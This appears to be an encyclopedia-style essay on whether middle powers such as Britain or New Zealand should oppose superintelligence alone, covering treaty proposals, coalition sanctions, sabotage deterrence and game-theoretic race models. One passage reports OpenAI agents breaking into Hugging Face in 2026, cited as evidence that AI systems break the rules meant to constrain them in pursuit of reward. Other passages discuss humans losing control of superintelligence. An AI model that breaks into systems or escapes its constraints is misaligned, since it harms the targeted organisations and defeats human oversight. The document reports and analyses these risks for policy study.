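# Whether middle powers should take unilateral stances against superintelligence development

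## What a unilateral stance is and who could take one

A unilateral stance against superintelligence is a position against building it that a state adopts regardless of what other states do. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and the companies that come closest are nearly all American or Chinese. The debate is therefore about whether other countries, such as Britain, Canada or Japan, should declare against superintelligence or ban it by law before the United States and China have agreed to anything. It also concerns whether such a stance would change how those two powers behave, and what the country taking it would lose.

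### Superintelligence and the race for it

Writers roughly agree on what superintelligence is but disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) first defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, then reserves the term superintelligence for AI far beyond that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes usages ranging from AI that outperforms the brightest individual minds to AI that outperforms all of humanity combined.

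A law against superintelligence has to specify what it forbids, and a ban on the finished system alone would apply only once the system existed. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, avoids this problem by also covering earlier work. Each party forbids artificial superintelligence (ASI) and any activity that would "materially advance toward ASI", on the ground that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. Read strictly, that wording covers much of what leading laboratories do now.

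A government's reasons for taking a stance depend on what it thinks ASI would do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds ASI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Under the extinction doctrine, humans would lose control of the system and probably die out or permanently lose their say. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves the economic and geopolitical order recognisable. A middle power that believes either of the first two doctrines stands to lose its independence or its people in a contest it has no part in. If the replacement doctrine is right, a state that bans the research may give up growth without averting a catastrophe. Experts also disagree about timing. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents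 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters have since moved their estimates to within a decade.

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than a state or company would without a rival. Building AGI without regard for safety is quicker than building it safely, so a developer who fears losing has a reason to drop precautions. The same fear encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder.

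As of late 2026, a handful of companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, places most of them in the United States but finds that the rest of the technology is more widely spread. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also starts from the dominance of the two great powers, and finds that no third state is trying to lead at the frontier. Even Mistral, the French company that markets itself as a frontier developer, has criticised the "religious" obsession with AGI.

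It is less clear than American politics suggests that both great powers are racing. In 2024 a congressional commission in Washington recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has also loosened export controls on advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing. Rendall and colleagues do not see China behaving, at least in public, as if it meant to reach ASI first. Chatham House interprets the record as showing that China has worked towards AGI since 2017 while officially giving priority to spreading less advanced AI through the economy. This evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, but if the public picture is roughly right, the race consists partly of Washington's beliefs about Beijing, which third countries might be able to influence.

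Loss of control became a less abstract worry in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, each published an investigation of the incident. Rendall and colleagues cite these investigations and an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, as evidence that, in pursuit of reward, AI systems already break the rules meant to constrain them.

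### Which states count as middle powers

Diplomats and scholars have never agreed on which states are middle powers. Some rank states by wealth, population and arms, and count those just below the great powers. Others look at conduct, such as whether a state often mediates disputes and works through international organisations. A narrower definition is useful for this subject, in which a middle power is a state that has real economic or diplomatic influence but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. Britain and France fit this definition, although most older lists count them as great powers because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

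The newer lists, made with AI in mind, also differ from one another. Chatham House includes sixteen states and the European Union, ranging from Singapore, which ranked third in the world on a 2024 index of AI capacity, to Vietnam, which ranked 58th. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, names Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, but does not mention Britain. CERRE groups Britain with Canada, Japan, Singapore "and others" for simplicity, but concedes that the group is not homogeneous. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses "middle power" most broadly, for every state that is not a great power.

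Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. Announced investments support this. In June 2025, South Korea announced $75 billion for its own AI, a large commitment for a country of its size. The figure announced that year for the American Stargate project was $500 billion.

Britain and New Zealand are at opposite ends of the dispute. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, grouped Britain with the "other middle powers" France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, and RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* calls it the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. However, an American company has owned it since 2014, so a British law would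 bind its work in London but not its parent company in California.

New Zealand has no frontier laboratory. It is also absent from Chatham House's table, but so is Australia, and the table covers only a sample of countries with AI strategies worth studying. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* includes New Zealand in an ideal coalition to build an allied frontier model. By contrast, a commentary on the New Zealand news site Scoop describes the country as at risk of being left behind and looking for help from "tech middle powers" such as India and South Korea, which suggests that New Zealand is not one itself.

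Asking what each country's stance would consist of is more useful than ruling on the label. A British ban could halt existing work and would require Britain to give something up. A New Zealand ban would halt nothing at present and require little sacrifice, so its effect would depend entirely on how others interpreted it. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice, because a government that did not mean it could say it just as easily. A "costly signal" is an act that observers believe because a less committed actor would not make the sacrifice it requires. The states that would lose the most by taking a stance are therefore the best placed to send a costly signal.

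### What a stance can consist of

The weakest stance is a declaration, a public statement of policy that creates no legal duty and no enforcement. Governments sign such texts readily. New Zealand signed the declaration of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in 2024, which the reporter Phil Pennington notes was a year late, and signed the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. Neither opposed superintelligence, but a declaration that did would not be legally binding either.

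Calling for a treaty goes a little further, because it proposes a specific instrument that other governments must either respond to or be seen to ignore. Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A state that adopted his position would still have no obligations until a treaty came into force.

The first stance with legal force is a national prohibition, a domestic law that forbids developing superintelligence on the state's own territory. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills for such a law in both the United States and Britain. The British one is the Sobel bill.

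Conditional market access is stronger still, because it reaches foreign companies, which may sell their models in the country only if they meet certain terms. These terms formally regulate sales, but Leicht points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that they regulate development in practice when a company cannot afford to lose the market or to build a separate product for it. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, after the EU's success in spreading its standards abroad, and the EU's AI Act is the usual example.

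The strongest measure is to withhold supplies that AI developers need. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and several other states are part of the semiconductor supply chain. Leicht grants that this is real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. Some proposals go beyond what would normally be called a stance. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out measures that escalate from export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation, and includes a claimed right of self-defence against the most dangerous research.

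That proposal is for a coalition, which advocates often conflate with other arrangements. A state acts alone when it goes ahead whether or not others join. Middle powers can also act jointly without the great powers, as in the Finnish-Norwegian call, or through the small partnerships built on complementary strengths that Liu recommends. Such a group still acts unilaterally towards Washington and Beijing, even though its members coordinate with each other. A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if other named states, or enough of them, do the same.

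*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a joint agreement that would take effect once its signatories held at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, a threshold meant to be reachable without a great power. Until then, members would avoid provoking stronger states and would not take on heavy burdens for a coalition too small to have leverage. No single state outside the United States and China has a fifth of world output, so no middle power could trigger the agreement alone. The paper also states that middle powers lack the means to influence the great powers unilaterally, and anyone who cites it in support of acting alone needs to address that claim.

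Other plans rely on the great powers to make an agreement possible, which middle powers would then sign. MIRI's draft treaty centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call in July for a deal among all major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

### How a stance might work, and how anyone could tell

A stance might affect the race by five routes. Each needs its own test, since a stance can succeed by one route and fail by the rest. A slowdown that follows an announcement is weak evidence that the stance worked, because an incident like the Hugging Face attack could have caused both the announcement and the slowdown.

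The simplest route is to stop development at home. This works if a laboratory drops or never starts work it would otherwise have done, and if that work does not reappear abroad (economists call this shift leakage). In Britain, the test would be whether Google DeepMind ended a project or moved it to California. Other countries may have more development to stop than the locations of frontier companies suggest. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, bans outside the great powers will have more work to prevent later than they do today.

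If one government's stance persuaded other middle powers, a second and a third government would adopt similar positions, cite the first as a reason, and act sooner than their domestic politics would otherwise have led them to. The last of these is hard to establish because governments follow the same news and hear from the same campaigners. Other governments may also free-ride, benefiting from another state's restraint without giving up anything themselves.

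A stance could also change what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe, or strengthen people there who already want restraint. A friendly mention in a speech would be weak evidence of such influence. Better evidence would be a foreign law cited in a legislative debate that supporters of restraint then won, or a negotiating position that shifted after talks with the state that took the stance. A stance can also backfire. Leicht reports that American safety advocates already have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas of governance, so any assessment of a stance's influence has to include the allies it embarrasses.

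Conditions on market access and withheld supplies work by imposing costs. They succeed if a company changes how it trains its models everywhere, or trains less, but not if it keeps the product out of one country and carries on, or if the great power replaces what it can no longer buy. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that a manufacturing bottleneck gives a country no leverage once the United States has rebuilt the capacity at home.

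The slowest route is to prepare a treaty. States that move early can settle definitions, try out inspections and train officials, so that a text is ready if a crisis makes the great powers want one. Leicht says supporters of the proposed AI "red lines" at the United Nations reason this way, but he does not believe Washington would ever let other countries dictate its AI policy. The claim that early preparation works can be fully tested only once there is a later agreement, by checking whether it adopts the early movers' wording or machinery. Until then, any evidence will be partial, such as American or Chinese officials agreeing to try a verification method, so the claim is difficult to refute or rely on.

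Any benefit from these routes has to be weighed against the harm to the state that acts. Leicht lists American retaliation, lost credibility at home for a movement that seems to put the world's interest before the nation's, and less bargaining power in other disputes because the country has used it on AI development. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* describes a strategy of treating every digital rule as a trade barrier and using bilateral pressure to dismantle the rules country by country. A state with a laboratory could lose it, along with the investment and researchers. Most middle powers are exposed through the models they import. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* asks what arrangements could guarantee them lasting access, and Forethought, a research group in Oxford, asks what Britain could realistically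 do if the United States cut it off.

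## What strategists advise middle powers to do

None of the main strategies for middle powers relies on one country acting alone. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, want a coalition large enough to coerce the United States and China. MIRI wants those two countries to lead a treaty that others join. Forethought advises middle powers to make themselves useful to the United States and bargain for protection, while Brookings and Chatham House look for ways to keep a choice of suppliers and mostly say little about superintelligence. Each plan still has implications for a country considering taking a stance alone. These differ mainly because the writers disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence and how large a lead it would give whoever built it.

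### A coalition without the great powers

The case for a coalition begins with *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the team behind the coalition plan. It predicts what states would do if AI took over most AI research, and its argument has four steps:

1. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
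2. The United States and China will therefore race for ASI unless an international arrangement stops them.
3. The race ends with one of them dominating the world, with humans losing control of the AI, or with a war that the losing side starts while it still can.
4. Middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it by acting separately.

The paper allows only partial exceptions to the fourth step. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by refusing to supply it, although the great powers would probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. However, AI research advances gradually, so neither side would know exactly which advance would trigger a strike, and the middle power could not show resolve by taking a small first step. The paper therefore regards this kind of deterrence as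 very unreliable.

Weak states have often responded to such danger by siding with a strong one. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager": a middle power backs the United States or China and hopes that its patron wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war on the way, and then chooses to respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the wager would have about a 24% chance of success.

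Siding with a great power may still be reasonable, even if the odds are poor, because a middle power that refuses to take sides is still in danger if the winner loses control of its ASI or a war breaks out. Chatham House describes aligning with one great power as the most coherent choice for many middle powers. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. Siding with a great power is a worse choice if something else could stop the race, and Conjecture and ControlAI believe that a coalition could.

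*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement whose members would first accept a verification system that stops anyone from developing ASI on their territory. It suggests using the monitoring articles of MIRI's draft treaty for this system. Members would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are precedents for such trade restrictions.

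Pressure on non-members would then rise with the danger of their research. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers each penalty, up to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. As a last resort, members could claim self-defence by treating the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. Conjecture and ControlAI defend this unusual step by arguing that nuclear rivals can deter each other indefinitely, whereas a country whose AI improves fastest might eventually have nothing to fear from anyone.

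The agreement would start once its members accounted for a fifth of world GDP and a fifth of world population. Trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually, one great power might gain more by joining and isolating its rival than by continuing to race, and the rival would then have to follow.

The first step of the argument also makes the great powers harder to coerce. If ASI promises total victory, Washington and Beijing will tolerate severe sanctions to get it, and the proposal concedes that even complete isolation may fail once they believe ASI is close. A commenter in an online discussion of the plan objected that leaders who expected ASI within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses. One of the plan's writers replied that the plan includes a right of self-defence for this reason, and that sanctions could slow the great powers'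 programmes while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence. On this account, the coalition's best chance comes while middle powers already expect ASI and the great powers do not, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

Another objection in the same exchange was that Washington could pressure members one at a time and reward those who left early. The writer accepted the point and suggested heavy penalties for leaving, though these would also make governments more reluctant to join. The writer relied more on the argument that a government has little reason to accept an American bribe if it expects its state to be dismantled even if ASI goes well.

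Leicht considers the proposal an honest account of what it would take to stop ASI from outside, and he thinks it shows that the task is politically impossible. The plan has no way out once it begins, its members would gain a lot by defecting, and their domestic politics would differ widely. He also expects Americans to resent an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent. Some safety advocates answer that preventing extinction is every government's first national interest, so the plan requires no altruism. Leicht replies that nobody has had much success with that argument.

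A middle power that imposed these sanctions alone would suffer the retaliation without having the leverage. A public promise to join once enough others do would require little sacrifice and would show hesitant governments that they might have company. Whether the larger sacrifice of imposing sanctions is worthwhile depends on whether ASI would give its owner power over everyone else or escape control.

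### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI believes that anyone who builds ASI with present methods will probably lose control of it and cause human extinction, and it argues that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. It says the halt must be global because other developers would otherwise catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next competitor might need a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a halt in a country well behind the frontier would gain the world almost no time.

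The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the estimated total for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would require anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and companies but not households.

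Limits on computation would soon become useless if research continued. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that would bring ASI closer or make violations harder to detect.

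Other countries would accept the same restrictions as the great powers but would have much less control over them. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that decides by unanimous consent and alone can approve amendments. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any monitored training run, so a British university would need both countries' permission to train a medium-sized model. Other members could request inspections and would help staff the division that oversees research. States with special leverage over AI might eventually join the council, but MIRI prefers to keep it small so that the rules can change quickly.

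Under the suggested path to adoption, most states would also wait to join until the United States and China had reached an agreement. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then begin notifying each other of major training runs, then jointly test ways of verifying limits, and finally turn these steps into an agreement. But MIRI wants diplomats to build international support from the start, and a middle power could help with that before any treaty exists.

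MIRI argues that a partial coalition can still work if it controls AI chips, the factories that make them and access to them through cloud services. It accepts much of the critics' objection that a treaty with gaps would hand the lead to whoever stayed outside. One reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, researchers might move to countries without the rules, and companies facing foreign competition would lobby their governments not to join. But under MIRI's plan, outsiders could not buy enough new hardware, their existing chips would wear out, and they could not rent computing power from members without inspectors noticing. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. States that joined would gain access to shared computing for safe uses, while holdouts would face import bans, sanctions and eventually sabotage.

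MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek a forbidden technology. North Korea is a troubling precedent because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, but MIRI thinks it would not survive even one unauthorised ASI. MIRI's argument about hardware is better. Making a modern AI chip requires several companies in different countries that outsiders would struggle to replace, so a coalition of all those countries would have more control over chips than the nuclear powers have over uranium.

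This argument does not support acting alone, because MIRI's partial coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies, and the states outside it are comparatively weak. The strongest AI developers would be outside a coalition of middle powers. Such a coalition might control some of the factories and machines that make chips, but American companies design most of those chips, and both great powers already own large stocks of them.

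*The Closing Window* (2026) gives another reason for starting with the great powers. They lead both AI development and world politics, so each could bring its allies into an agreement. That becomes harder if more countries develop advanced AI or stop aligning with either side. A middle power could therefore weaken a future treaty by building a rival frontier programme. A domestic ban would instead help the negotiators by giving them one fewer developer to persuade.

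The political obstacle remains enormous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, whereas the chip designer Nvidia's stock alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. He acknowledges that comparing a market with a company's stock value is rough, but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose. He thinks an AI treaty would have one advantage, because ASI would also destroy whoever built it, so a government that understood the risk would want to stop for its own sake.

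A lone stance fits this strategy as preparation for a treaty, since a country that had already passed a ban could show how courts and inspectors apply it. Acting early would strain small states most, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. MIRI expects the great powers to pay for much of the monitoring at first, which gives other governments a financial reason to wait. Its strategy depends on the claim that researchers will not learn to control ASI before someone builds it. Anyone who thinks researchers probably will learn to control it in time has much less reason to accept American and Chinese inspectors.

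### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way to restrain the race without a treaty, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed about to obtain ASI alone, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres or power supply. A government that expects this has less to gain from rushing. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither side in the Cold War could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

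To take part independently, a middle power would have to discover how far a foreign project had advanced, damage it, and withstand the response. Britain and France come closest because they have capable intelligence services and their own nuclear weapons. But either would probably be attacking the United States, the ally it relies on for much of its defence. The coalition plan is meant to make such threats more believable by imposing many economic penalties before using force and by spreading the retaliation among members.

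*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests agreements that would help such a regime work, and middle powers could support them without threatening anyone. Governments might prohibit data centres in bunkers or on submarines, where rivals could neither observe nor reach them. They could also track the location of AI chips, which would make a project harder to hide. A middle power could adopt both rules without waiting for others. The rules would matter most in countries that attract large foreign data centres.

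The legal basis for an attack is weaker than its supporters suggest. *Article XII*, an earlier version of MIRI's treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of ASI might require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether it lets a state strike first. MIRI's later draft adds safeguards that require attackers to exhaust the alternatives (except in an emergency), limit collateral harm and explain themselves publicly. The Executive Council would then review the attack, so the United States would be one of the two judges of a middle power's strike on an American data centre.

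A threat that a state could not carry out would at best be ignored and at worst provoke a much stronger country. A domestic ban might make a capable state's threats more convincing. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to punish violators. If Britain closed its own frontier research, it would show that it took the danger seriously, but not that it would attack an ally. Sabotage makes sense only for a government that believes a rival's ASI would end its country's independence or kill its people, because no smaller harm would justify the risk of war.

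### Keeping leverage and binding the winner

Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, and it imagines the United States producing as much as 99% of world GDP as a result. In its essay, Forethought notes that Washington needs allies to stay ahead of China, and advises middle powers to exchange their help for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. It does not ask them to prevent either outcome.

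In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they could while AI improved. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies once they go public, and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would cost its makers dearly. They would also support American foreign policy. If Washington still refused access, they would need a credible alternative, and the only one Forethought can think of is being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

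Forethought hopes that access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI companies may capture only a small share of the wealth their systems create, because customers also need factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. The argument is weaker if AI can replace the workers and experts or design better factories. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that national control over AI may be a "pipe dream" for middle powers if advanced models can speed up AI development itself.

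In the second stage, middle powers would insure themselves against that outcome by demanding that American superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought thinks the United States might agree, since it could still become immensely rich and would lose only an option it does not especially want. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and not attack American data centres.

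Forethought acknowledges that this promise would be strange. For the commitment to hold, the American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its data centres. In effect, Americans would permanently surrender military and political power to a machine. Besides checking how developers trained the system, foreign inspectors would have to judge whether it could withstand every later attempt to overpower it, which Forethought likens to predicting the winner of a civil war. Forethought therefore expects a gradual transfer of control and recommends modest early demands, such as publication of the rules of behaviour for AI that the American government uses.

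The plan also assumes that developers can give a superintelligence a lasting commitment and know that they have succeeded. MIRI believes that nobody can do this with present methods. If MIRI is right, the second stage would not protect middle powers, and a pause is the only safe demand. But if the danger of losing control is small, Forethought's objection to a pause is much stronger, because the United States would give up great wealth for little extra safety.

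Forethought recommends demanding a pause or slowdown if the United States appears to be heading for total dominance. It sees this as a temporary measure that Washington might refuse, and warns that middle powers will lose leverage the longer they wait. An early declaration against ASI would therefore be useful if it served as an opening bid in negotiations over access, but harmful if it angered the supplier and won nothing in return. An outright domestic ban would give up a concession that the country might have traded.

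One reader of the essay pointed out that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still registered in Britain, which gives the British government the drastic option of taking them over. Another asked whether middle powers would remain a bloc when only a few of them can build large data centres, or would each make a separate deal with the United States. Separate deals would undermine the plan, since the United States could replace one ally's support much more easily than that of all of them. Forethought also admits that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could bring it sooner, and that a world with more strong states might be more prone to war and reckless competition.

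### Preserving a choice of suppliers

Brookings and Chatham House worry more about dependence on foreign AI than about ASI. Such dependence has already caused disruption. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", under which middle powers would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the technology than about its price.

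Governments would create a market for these products by promising to buy them. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year, while at most €10 billion of public money is on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". A binding commitment to direct even a small share of ordinary purchasing to these products could therefore matter more than new subsidies.

Chatham House offers middle powers four options. A country can specialise in a component that others need, as the Netherlands has done with chipmaking machines. It can also align with a great power, pool resources with its neighbours, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does. Each option has drawbacks. A country that specialises has to guess which components will matter in the 2030s, and pooling requires partners who trust each other. Hedging takes considerable technical skill and may make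 every supplier suspicious.

These strategies conflict with the coalition plan on one important point. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their place in the chip supply chain to exert pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects the United States to resist even shared purchasing. As evidence, it cites a draft State Department letter telling members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, that they cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters, which reported the draft, could not determine whether officials would send it. If Washington would object to shared purchasing, it would presumably object more strongly to a law condemning the main goal of its leading AI companies.

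For a country following this advice, a lone declaration against ASI would be harmful if it endangered access to American technology and irrelevant otherwise. That conclusion assumes that AI will change slowly enough for buyers to switch suppliers and for new capacity to matter. Neither institution defends this assumption. Chatham House explicitly declines to say which future for AGI is most likely, and Brookings does not discuss superintelligence. The EU does not expect its first gigafactories to operate until mid-2028, and Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants others to build around, plans one of its main robotics models for about 2030. If ASI arrived before then, much of the investment would come too late.

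The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a more ambitious kind of pooling, in which mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together. It argues that countries that adopt American or Chinese AI become vulnerable to exploitation, while those that avoid it fall behind, and that joint development could let them escape this dilemma. Opponents of superintelligence have reason to be wary, since the project could add another competitor to the race and another party to any treaty. A legal ban on ASI in the participating countries could reduce that danger if it clearly distinguished advanced AI from the systems it forbade.

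Leicht reaches similar advice from the opposite starting point. He takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously but still wants safety advocates in middle powers to stop trying to control its development. He wants them to work instead on defending against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, protecting workers whose income might otherwise go to American companies, and preventing wars that new technology could set off. Europe's rearmament gives governments money and a political reason to build such defences now.

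Unlike the other disagreements, this one is largely about influence. Someone who thinks ASI might kill everyone could favour a stance even if it had only a small chance of stopping ASI. Leicht answers that the attempt damages the credibility advocates need for work that could succeed. He leaves open that middle powers might influence AI development later, if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests. That would take years, and MIRI expects a ban to become harder to enforce each year as algorithms and chips improve.

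## What game theory says about restraint by states outside the race

Whether a middle power can influence the race depends on why the United States and China would race and what might make them stop. Game theorists study such problems by writing down what each player gets from every combination of choices. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. In the main models of an AI race, the racers are the only players. A country outside the race can therefore affect the outcome only through something the racers already respond to, such as how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be, what they lose by racing, or how many rivals they have.

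### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a precaution level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

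The teams' choices depend on the number of teams (n), how much each minds being beaten (e, for enmity) and how much ability matters compared with risk-taking (μ). If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which means complete safety. With μ and e both set to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces that probability to zero.

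The formula gives every team the same chance of winning, so removing one team of three would cut the risk from 67% to 50%. This seems to favour a ban in any country with a laboratory, but a team that is far behind adds much less risk, and a ban in a country without a laboratory removes no team. Outsiders might do more by reducing enmity, for instance by mediating between the racers. Publishing what each side can do would be a riskier way to help. With two teams and the same parameter values, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn their own abilities or each other's, because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to skimp on safety.

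In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and ask when two states would each choose a moratorium out of self-interest. One state, the frontrunner, may have a lead over the other, the laggard. Each state either races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes it slower but completely safe. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0, when the loser gets as much as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states get −C.

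A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1,

and a state whose rival is racing should still pause if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1.

Here s is the safety of a racing project (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

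| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Under the conditions in the top row, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 times, each pauses regardless. In the other rows, states are more willing to pause when the winner gains less or when nobody is sure how to build ASI.

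If one state is ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by dropping precautions. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. The laggard pauses only if C is at least about 3.6, whereas the frontrunner pauses once C reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard races. If the United States is ahead and C lies between those figures, outsiders need to persuade Beijing rather than the American public, because China would be the state still racing.

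The moratorium in this model is milder than the bans campaigners want, because states that pause still build ASI eventually and one of them still wins. A permanent ban would rule out winning, so a confident frontrunner would like it less than the model's thresholds suggest.

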